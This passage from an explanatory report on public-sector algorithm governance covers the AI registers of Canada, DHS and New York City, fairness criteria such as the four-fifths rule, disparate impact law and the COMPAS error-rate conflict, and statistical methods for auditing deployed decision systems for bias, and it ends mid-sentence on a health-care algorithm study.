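The Canadian government published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry. They counted the systems by user, department, stage of development and supplier. They also labelled what each written description said about the algorithm, the bureaucratic procedures around it and the discretion of staff, and noted subjects the descriptions left out. One researcher did the initial labelling and settled doubtful cases with the other three. They did not calculate how often separate coders would have agreed, so their counts are firmer evidence than their readings of the text.

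About 39% of the systems were in use and 44% were still in development. Departments had built 43% themselves and got 38% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About a fifth of the systems used personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

Government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems, but a system used only by employees can still affect the public. For example, Canada's border agency has a tool called Fuzzy Search, or SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. The tool's effect on people depends heavily on whether officers may ignore a flag or must stop the traveller, yet the register entry has almost nothing about how officers review flags.

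Das and colleagues found similar gaps across the register. Entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some described a system as a pilot or an experiment, so readers at least know it may not work well. Others stressed accuracy and efficiency even for error-prone tasks such as checking identity documents, and many didn't mention uncertainty. Das and colleagues do not count the entries in each group, so readers can't easily tell how common the worst cases are.

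They argue that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" instead of as decisions that people might contest. The form itself may partly explain this. The fields they list cover capabilities, data sources and results, but not error rates, training or outcomes by group. An official could fill in every field without giving readers any way to detect systematic bias.

Some systems are missing altogether. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and a reader can't tell whether those absent from the register use no AI or have failed to report it. The immigration department's Chinook, which officers use to process applications for visas and work and study permits, does not appear under that name, although critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the department had excluded it or listed it under another name. If a register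 is limited to "AI", officials can leave out software that affects people's lives by classifying it as something else.

### The Homeland Security inventory

The American form includes harder questions, at least about some tools. Under OMB's rules of April 2025, a use is *high-impact* if the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm, train its staff and give people a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026.

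OMB presumes that certain AI uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular tool is not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses in DHS's January 2026 inventory and another 46 that the department had exempted this way. DHS's usual reason was that the software only supported a human decision.

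One exempted tool is ELITE, which Palantir makes for ICE. DHS justified the exemption by saying that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data". The news site 404 Media obtained a user guide that describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be current. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites later reporting and an officer's sworn testimony that ICE also uses the tool to find "target rich" areas. If so, its output affects where officers go as well as whose address they look up.

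Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects to the same reasoning in the entry for DHS's surveillance towers. The towers scan the border and alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS says the software "merely alerts", but agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts largely determine where they go. Froude's argument is hard to rebut for the decision to send an agent, but weaker for the arrest, since an agent sees the person before making it.

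DHS revised the inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. The department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, but some other changes made it harder to follow what had happened to a tool.

| Tool | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
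| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact, with safeguards described | Exempted without a reason; safeguards erased |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | In use; safeguards "in-progress" | Back to a pilot without a reason; safeguards erased |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | Not yet deployed | In use since June 2025 |
| AskTSA, which sorts passengers' queries | Listed | Entry deleted without a reason |
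| Answer Engine, a screening tool | Not high-impact | High-impact, with safeguards described; appeals "not applicable" |

The change to the licence plate tool matters because OMB exempts small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards. The translation tool, which ICE uses in immigration interviews, had been running for months when the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. They also argued, as EconoTimes reports, that the public can't assess the risks and effects of particular systems from the inventory. Yet GAO had found in February that the January version contained the required information. These findings are compatible because GAO checked whether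 the information was there, not whether the tools worked. An agency can also fill in a form without revealing much. For example, when asked whether it monitors Mobile Fortify for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another DHS agency operates.

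The rules on bias have become weaker. OMB's 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 version still calls for impact assessments that cover data on protected groups, but EconoTimes notes that it does not repeat the 2024 requirement. ICE could therefore complete the entry for Mobile Fortify without disclosing whether the app misidentifies Black people more often than White people.

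### New York City's longest list

New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under a city law. The state comptroller's first audit of how the agencies govern their own AI, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled four agencies, including the police and the education department. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" and made three recommendations.

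A follow-up appeared on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations. It still had no finished procedures for approving tools or monitoring their accuracy and bias, and people in the city government still disagreed about what counted as AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relied on agencies to declare their own tools, that some risk assessments were voluntary, and that the comptroller found no complete inventory.

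The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of tools. That is some evidence of progress, but it doesn't answer the comptroller's criticism, because a list can grow when agencies use more tools as well as when they report more of them. To know how much is missing, someone has to look for undeclared tools, for example by comparing the list with purchasing records. Self-reporting is particularly unreliable for finding bias, because an agency that has never examined a tool may not realise that it has anything to report.

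### What outsiders have done with registers

Even poor registers have been useful to people outside government. In its January inventory, DHS officially confirmed for the first time that the Japanese company NEC supplies the technology behind Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Anyone who wants to test the app for bias now knows whose software to examine. Froude could challenge the department's reasoning about the surveillance towers because the department had to write it down. Reporters could also compare successive versions of an inventory and ask why an entry had changed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, told FedScoop that the department had described the safeguards for its traveller identity app "but then deleted the evidence of it".

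Lawmakers have also asked questions, though registers did not always prompt them. 404 Media first reported the use of Mobile Fortify, and Democratic members of Congress had begun to scrutinise the app before it appeared in the inventory. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026) records that House members Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held an unofficial hearing on ICE's technology in July 2026. Leaks and reporting often reveal more than an official entry, as with ELITE, but a department has to defend its own entry rather than dispute it as it could a leak.

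The July inventory also showed that ICE had retired two high-impact tools. The "Hurricane Score" had rated migrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while awaiting a decision. The other tool, in use only since January, had screened job applicants' CVs. Outside experts criticised both kinds of tool, but FedScoop reports no official reason for retiring them, so it is unclear whether publicity contributed.

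### Which parts of accountability were missing

In Bovens's terms, the Canadian register provides an actor and a partial account, but no forum with a duty to question it. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". A traveller who finds Fuzzy Search on the list learns that it exists but gets no way to challenge a flag. Canada requires impact assessments for automated decision systems, and readers could find some answers in them. But Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 automated government tools, of which only 4% had a publicly available assessment.

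DHS does have a forum, since it reports to OMB, whose rules require the department to stop using any tool that lacks the required safeguards. But the arrangement lacks independent judgement, because DHS decides for itself whether a tool is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a new departmental policy also lets this officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. People affected by the tools have little chance to object. For the Answer Engine, the department declared appeals "not applicable", although Bowman warned that an error could lead to someone being detained.

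In New York City, an independent forum has twice asked questions and reached a judgement, but it lacked a complete account from the agencies. The comptroller's recommendations were not enough to get one within three years. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns. The City Council has passed laws to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, which would evaluate agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints. When the follow-up audit appeared, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

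## Turning fairness into a test that a system can fail

An office that evaluates a city's decision systems can do little with a rule that they must be fair, because its staff need to know what to measure and which results count as failures. A usable criterion is more like the promise suggested earlier for the hiring tool, that women will pass at no less than 90% of the men's rate in every job each year. Whoever writes such a promise has to choose which groups to compare, which decision to count, how to express the gap, where to set the pass mark and which decisions to pool. Changing any of these choices can make the same software fail a test it would otherwise have passed.

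### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest criteria compare how often each group receives the favourable decision. They need two formulas:

- selection rate = people selected from the group ÷ people in the group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, only a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the employer just passes. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the employer would have failed.

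A gap of this size could easily come from luck. Of the 200 applicants, 90 advanced, or 45%. Even if men and women had the same 45% chance, their rates would usually differ a little, typically by about 7 percentage points. Statisticians divide the observed gap by this typical difference, the standard error, to get a figure known as z:

z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, because luck produces a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Luck produces a gap at least as large as the one in the example about 16% of the time. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and advanced at the same rates as before, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but z would be about 4.5, and luck would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 hiring rounds.

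A fixed ratio therefore raises false alarms about small groups of applicants, as in the earlier warehouse example, where the result depended on a single woman. It can also miss real gaps at large employers. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 50% of the men and 45% of the women pass, the ratio is 0.9, which easily passes the rule. Yet z is about 7, and 500 fewer women pass than would at the men's rate.

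Ferrara makes the same criticism and proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a statistical test that suits the size of the group. The auditor would also work out the smallest disparity the test could detect. In the example with 100 applicants in each group, the gap would have to reach about 14 points to be significant, and with 20 in each group, about 31 points. An employer with 40 applicants could therefore report "no significant difference" even if its tool was badly biased.

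Statistical significance alone is a poor criterion too. With a million applicants in each group, a gap of a fifth of a percentage point would be significant, though few people would think it mattered much. An auditor needs to know both how large the gap is and how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap that large.

The ratio also depends on how selective the decision is. If 90% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is 0.89. If 20% of men and 10% of women pass, it is 0.5, although the gap is 10 points in both cases. In the first case, the tool rejects women twice as often as men, but the four-fifths rule does not account for this because it compares only pass rates.

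### Disparate impact in US law

The four-fifths rule comes from an older law that has more steps. The rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though many people who build hiring tools treat it that way.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion critical of how the law has developed, recounts the case against the Duke Power company, which required either a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with job performance. Lower courts found that the company had not discriminated intentionally, but in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that the law also covers practices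 that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, as opposed to *disparate treatment*, which is intentional. A disparate impact case under Title VII now has three steps:

1. The person who complains must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
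3. If the employer succeeds, the person can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

In the version of the supermarket chain's hiring tool described earlier, applicants received 20 extra points if they had no long gap in employment, and 36% of women passed compared with 52% of men. A rejected woman would have to identify the 20 points as the cause of the difference in pass rates. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that it was not enough to show that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white, because many innocent causes could explain such figures.

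The chain would then need evidence that people with unbroken employment do better work in its warehouses. Employers usually get this from a *validity study*, which might compare applicants' scores with their later performance. Under the 1989 ruling, the woman would have had to persuade the court that the chain had no such justification, but Congress moved that burden to employers in 1991. If the chain produced convincing evidence, she could propose dropping the 20 points and lowering the cut-off so that as many people passed as before. Men and women would then pass at the same rate, and the two sides would argue about whether the chain got equally good workers.

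The search for alternatives matters more for software than it did for diplomas. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, noted in its guidance on algorithms, *Select Issues* (2023), that a vendor may produce several comparably effective versions of a tool during development. According to the EEOC, an employer may be liable if it fails to adopt a less discriminatory version that was under consideration. It may also be liable if its vendor wrongly told it that the tool had no adverse impact.

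The four-fifths rule addresses only the disparity, and even for that it is a rough guide. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) traces it to guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978 to decide which employers to investigate. If an employer's selection rates satisfied the rule, the agencies would generally not ask for a validity study. These studies were expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay above the threshold, and the rule became far more prominent than a rule of thumb should be.

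The guidelines (EEOC, 2024) allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in unusual applicants. Employers must also keep records of how their procedures affect each group. If an employer lacks these records and employs unusually few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

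Courts have been even less attached to the rule. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the rule had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and judges usually rely on tests of statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim show from the case law that a ratio below 0.8 is only sometimes enough to make the employer justify its practice, and that an employer with a higher ratio can still lose.

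Researchers and software toolkits nevertheless often label the ratio itself "disparate impact", a habit that *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* criticises. A vendor that runs such a toolkit does not learn whether its criteria are relevant to the job or whether a less discriminatory tool exists. Conversely, a strength test for people who carry heavy loads might fail the four-fifths rule and still be lawful.

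A deeper objection to disparate impact is that it can push employers towards the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case of a fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, that discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done best and it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court found in 2009 that discarding the results was itself intentional discrimination, since the department had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

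The objection is strongest when an employer changes the results after seeing who passed. It is weaker when a vendor drops an irrelevant criterion for everybody while still designing the tool, which the EEOC's 2023 guidance generally allowed. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that measured a disparity could struggle to correct it. The EEOC now plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, but the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statute remains in force for private plaintiffs and state agencies.

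### Measuring mistakes instead of pass rates

Equal selection rates don't show that a tool makes good decisions about either group, and they can hide unequal treatment. Ferrara points out that a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. To detect this, an auditor can train a second model to predict people's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

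Another approach is to count mistakes. Suppose a welfare office uses a tool to flag claims for fraud investigation. The tool examines 1,000 claims from Group A, of which 300 are wrongful, and 1,000 from Group B, of which 150 are wrongful. These shares, 30% and 15%, are the groups' *base rates*. Suppose also that the office eventually learns whether each claim was wrongful, which a real office could rarely do.

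In each group, the tool flags 60% of the wrongful claims, and 60% of the claims it flags are wrongful. So it flags 300 claims from Group A (180 wrongful and 120 valid) and 150 from Group B (90 wrongful and 60 valid).

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged claims ÷ all claims | 30% | 15% |
| Precision | wrongful claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims | 60% | 60% |
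| Detection rate | wrongful claims flagged ÷ all wrongful claims | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | wrongful claims missed ÷ all wrongful claims | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | valid claims flagged ÷ all valid claims | 17.1% | 7.1% |

The office could truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable for both groups and that the tool catches the same share of wrongful claims in both, even though the tool is 2.4 times as likely to flag a person with a valid claim in Group A as in Group B. The tool would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. The favourable decision is not being flagged, which happens to 70% of Group A and 85% of Group B, so the impact ratio is 0.82.

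### Why the measures conflict

The gap in false positive rates follows from the other figures. Write *p* for the base rate. Out of *N* claims, *pN* are wrongful, and the tool flags *pN* × detection rate of them. Precision then determines how many valid claims it flags as well. If 60% of flags are right and 40% are wrong, there are 40/60 wrong flags for every right one, or (1 − precision) ÷ precision in general. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of valid claims, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

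false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

For Group A this is 0.30/0.70 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60 = 0.171. For Group B it is 0.15/0.85 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.60 = 0.071. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the base rates. A larger share of Group A makes wrongful claims, so more of its members are flagged, more are flagged by mistake, and those mistakes fall on a smaller group of innocent people.

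The office could lower Group A's false positive rate to 7.1% by flagging fewer of its claims. But if precision stayed at 60%, the tool would catch only about 74 of the 300 wrongful claims in Group A, instead of 180. To keep catching 180, the office would need a better tool or more information to raise precision for Group A to about 78%, and flags would then no longer be equally reliable for both groups. The office could also make the rates equal by wrongly flagging more people in Group B, but that would help nobody.

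A better tool reduces the harm but leaves some of the inequality. If precision and detection both rose to 90%, the false positive rates would fall to 4.3% for Group A and 1.8% for Group B. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2.5, but innocent people in Group A would still be 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. An auditor would report a large improvement when measuring the gap as a difference, but none when measuring it as a ratio.

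### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, Northpointe's software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often as White defendants.

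Northpointe replied that its scores were equally precise, since about the same share of Black and White defendants rated high-risk reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

Both sides had described the scores correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula above and applied it to 6,150 of the Broward County defendants. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates differ, a tool that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Some critics had complained that ProPublica set the threshold for "high-risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at the higher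 threshold they preferred.

Different base rates explain only part of the imbalance. If precision and detection had been equal for both groups, the base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also caught a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants. Northpointe could have narrowed the gap in false positives, but only by letting COMPAS miss more of the Black defendants who reoffended.

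The base rates may also be skewed, because the researchers could not observe crimes directly and relied on records of people the police had caught. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that predicts the records accurately will reproduce that disparity.

Chouldechova also showed how to calculate harm from error rates. Suppose a court gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the group with the higher false positive rate then gets longer sentences on average. The gap equals the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. The same calculation works for the welfare office. If the office suspends payments for 30 days whenever the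 tool flags a claim, people with valid claims lose an average of 5.1 days of payments in Group A and 2.1 days in Group B.

### A proof about risk scores

The formula concerns a tool that sorts people into two categories. One might hope to avoid the conflict by reporting a probability instead and leaving the threshold to somebody else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work either. They considered three conditions:

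- *Calibration within groups*: among people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive cases, such as wrongful claims.
- *Balance for the positive class*: positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or if it predicts perfectly. A calculation with the welfare office's claims shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. Let *y* be the average score of wrongful claims and *x* the average score of valid ones. Balance requires *x* and *y* each to be the same in both groups. Then *p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, or (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*). For Group A this means 0.70*x* = 0.30(1 − *y*), and for Group B it means 0.85*x* = 0.15(1 − *y*).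 Both equations hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the tool would have to give every valid claim a score of 0 and every wrongful claim a score of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judgement, because it doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the score. A welfare office that replaced its tool with experienced investigators would face the same conflict, and would probably have fewer records for detecting it.

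The proofs show that an imperfect tool cannot treat groups with different base rates equally on every measure, but one imperfect tool can still be less fair than another on all of them. A vendor that answers a complaint by saying that fairness is mathematically impossible still has to explain why it chose its particular balance of errors.

### Who should choose the measure

The choice of measure affects people differently. Someone with a valid claim has most reason to care about the false positive rate. An investigator may want precision to be equal across groups, because otherwise a flag is weaker evidence of fraud for one group than for the other. A taxpayer may care more about how much fraud the tool catches. Mathematics can show the trade-offs, but not whose interests should come first, because fairness, as Chouldechova puts it, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

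The right measure also depends on the use, as defenders of broad ethics guidelines say. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can make sense in employment or university admissions but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The right measure also depends on what happens to the people a tool selects. If the welfare office used its flags to offer help with complicated forms, the main concern would be the people it missed, so the false negative rate would matter more.

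Vendors know their tools best, but they also want to sell them. Gerchick and colleagues describe a risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most flattering result. A vendor can do much the same by choosing the measure after seeing the figures. For example, the maker of the fraud tool could advertise equal precision, equal detection and compliance with the four-fifths rule, and leave out the false positive rates.

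Lawmakers have more authority to choose a fairness standard, and a common standard makes it possible to compare tools. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no pass mark. Setting one would give the law more force, but it would also give vendors a target. Raghavan and Kim worry about developers who use a selection ratio as a design goal. A vendor could raise the impact ratio for women by passing some women at random. The tool would be no better at recognising good female applicants, and the women passed at random might do badly in the job and seem to justify the old bias.

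Raghavan and Kim therefore recommend combining such ratios with other tests during development, when more information is available. A vendor that has performance records for a client's current staff can check whether its scores predict performance equally well for men and women. After a hiring round, however, nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Deployers can judge better than lawmakers how much harm a mistake would do in their own work. That is a reason to let them choose a measure, and to make them publish the choice before they see the results and defend it to people who can object. The welfare office might announce that it will wrongly flag no more than 10% of valid claims in any group, because a suspended payment can leave a family unable to pay the rent. The present tool would fail in Group A. To pass at the same precision, it could catch only about 105 of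 that group's 300 wrongful claims instead of 180. The office would have to say whether it would accept that drop, pay for a better tool or stop suspending payments before an investigator has looked at the claim. A claimants' organisation could argue that 10% was still too high.

Few deployers are likely to do this voluntarily. A published disparity can become evidence in a lawsuit, and the National Law Review advises employers to analyse their workforce data under attorney-client privilege, which keeps the results confidential. Deployers may also choose a measure that is easy to meet and defend it badly. A legal minimum would solve part of this problem, particularly for common decisions such as hiring, where the law already requires employers to justify certain disparities.

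The most useful minimum may be requiring the office to publish the counts behind its chosen measure. For the fraud tool, these are the numbers of wrongful and valid claims in each group and how many of each the tool flagged. Anyone who disagreed with the office's choice could then calculate the measure they preferred. An outsider could not work out from the precision and detection rates alone that innocent people in Group A were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged.

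## Measuring bias in a system already in use

Auditors have two main ways to measure bias in a decision system that is already in use. They can analyse the deployer's records of past decisions, which show how real people fared. They can also run a *paired test*, submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the first name. Records can reveal a disparity that nobody suspected, but they rarely prove its cause. A paired test shows whether the signal itself changed the decision, but it can miss bias that works through other information on the form.

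### Analysing decision records

An auditor who examines the supermarket chain's records starts by deciding which applications to count. Someone who applied to five warehouses could count once or five times. If the auditor leaves out people who gave up halfway through the online form, the audit will miss any effect of the form putting off one group more than another. People who never heard about the jobs aren't in the records, so it also helps to compare the applicants with the local workforce.

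The auditor then links each application to the applicant's group and calculates each group's selection rate at every stage. Suppose the tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, recruiters interview some of those who pass, and warehouse managers hire some of the people interviewed. In the table, a z above 1.96 means that the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio | z |
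|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Recruiters interview | 200 of 500 (40%) | 162 of 450 (36%) | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Managers hire | 100 of 200 (50%) | 73 of 162 (45%) | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 73 of 1,000 (7.3%) | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it because the ratios multiply (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73). An auditor who looked only at the tool would report an impact ratio of 0.90. One who looked only at applications and hires would find the larger disparity but couldn't tell at which stage the women had dropped out.

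The usual formula for z treats every application as independent evidence. If one woman sends the same CV to five warehouses and the tool rejects it each time, the auditor learns little more from the five rejections than from one. The auditor can count each person once or use a method that groups each person's applications. Making many comparisons also makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor tests 20 warehouses separately at the 5% level, about one will show a significant gap by chance even if none discriminates. As a simple precaution, the auditor can divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

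Auditors can compare only men and women with similar records, so that differences in qualifications don't look like bias, but they need to justify each factor they adjust for. Adjusting for a forklift licence is reasonable if the job requires one. In the earlier example of 20 extra points for unbroken employment, however, comparing only people with the same gaps would remove the disparity from the results, because the auditor would be treating the suspect criterion as a legitimate qualification.

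### Finding out who belongs to which group

The most direct way to learn which groups applicants belong to is to ask them. Their own answers are more accurate than any database, but some won't answer, perhaps because they fear the employer will use the information against them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a Barcelona employment agency and found that 24% of its records lacked the candidate's gender. An auditor can calculate how much leaving out such candidates might change a result, but can't tell whether it actually changed the result.

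Auditors can instead link the decisions to records that somebody else holds, such as a population register. This can cover nearly everyone, including people who would have left the question blank. But links fail when people change their names, move house or share a name with someone else, which may happen more often in one group than another. The records may also describe a different characteristic from the one the auditors need. For example, a nationality register gives little information about the ethnicity of citizens whose parents immigrated. The chain's own payroll would be a poor source because it leaves out the people who were rejected.

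If neither approach is possible, auditors can infer group membership from names and addresses. First names usually indicate sex. For race, a common US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 4,000 of the country's residents from each other group. A Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live there, so the auditor multiplies the 30 by four, which gives weights of 120 for Black, 60 for White and 10 for other groups. The probability that the applicant is Black is 120 ÷ 190, or 63%.

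Wrong guesses about applicants' race usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the tool passes 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If a fifth of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other, the auditor will measure rates of 47% and 38%. The ratio becomes 0.81, and the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

That calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to who passes. In practice, the method tends to classify Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods as White. If those people are better off than other Black applicants and pass more often, the auditor will count their passes as White and underestimate the Black selection rate. Wrong guesses can therefore also exaggerate a disparity.

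### Running a paired test

In a paired test, the auditor chooses the signal of group membership, such as a name, and doesn't need to know anybody's real group. Suppose the auditor takes 500 applications for warehouse jobs and makes two copies of each, the first with a man's name and the second with a woman's. The hiring tool scores all 1,000. Both copies advance in 200 pairs and neither does in 210. Only the copy with the man's name advances in 60 pairs, and only the copy with the woman's name in 30. The selection rate is therefore 52% for applications with men's names and 46% for those with women's names.

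The 410 pairs with matching results don't show which name the tool prefers, so the standard test, *McNemar's test*, ignores them. If the name made no difference, each of the other 90 pairs would be as likely to favour the man as the woman, like the toss of a coin. The test compares the actual split with an even one:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A result of 10 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the auditor had instead compared 500 men's applications with 500 unrelated women's applications and found the same selection rates, z would have been 1.9, just short of significance. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both applications in a pair have the same qualifications.

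Names are imperfect signals of race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which examines how language models summarise CVs, uses first names from lists that researchers built with voter and mortgage records. Its labels describe the race and gender a name suggests, rather than anyone's actual identity. A name can also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. If an auditor used only a few names, the tool might be reacting to something about them other than race or gender. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group.

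A paired test also can't detect the effect of the 20 points for unbroken employment. Both applications in a pair have the same work history, so the tool gives them the same score and appears fair. The disparity in pass rates would show up in the chain's records, but to find it by testing, the auditor would have to suspect that employment gaps matter and vary those too.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, combines the two methods by starting from recorded decisions. The software replaces a person's group characteristics and known proxies with those of the favoured group, scores the application again and flags it if the result changes, so reviewers know which rejections to reconsider. Barach tried this on census data, with high income standing in for a job offer. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would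 find 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if they chose cases by group alone. But the test counts people as harmed only if replacing the listed characteristics changes their result, so both the method and the measure of its success miss bias that operates through unlisted proxies.

### A health programme with the wrong target

An auditor can follow all these steps and still miss a bias in the target that the tool predicts. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study of software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme and referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors,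 who decided whether they would benefit.

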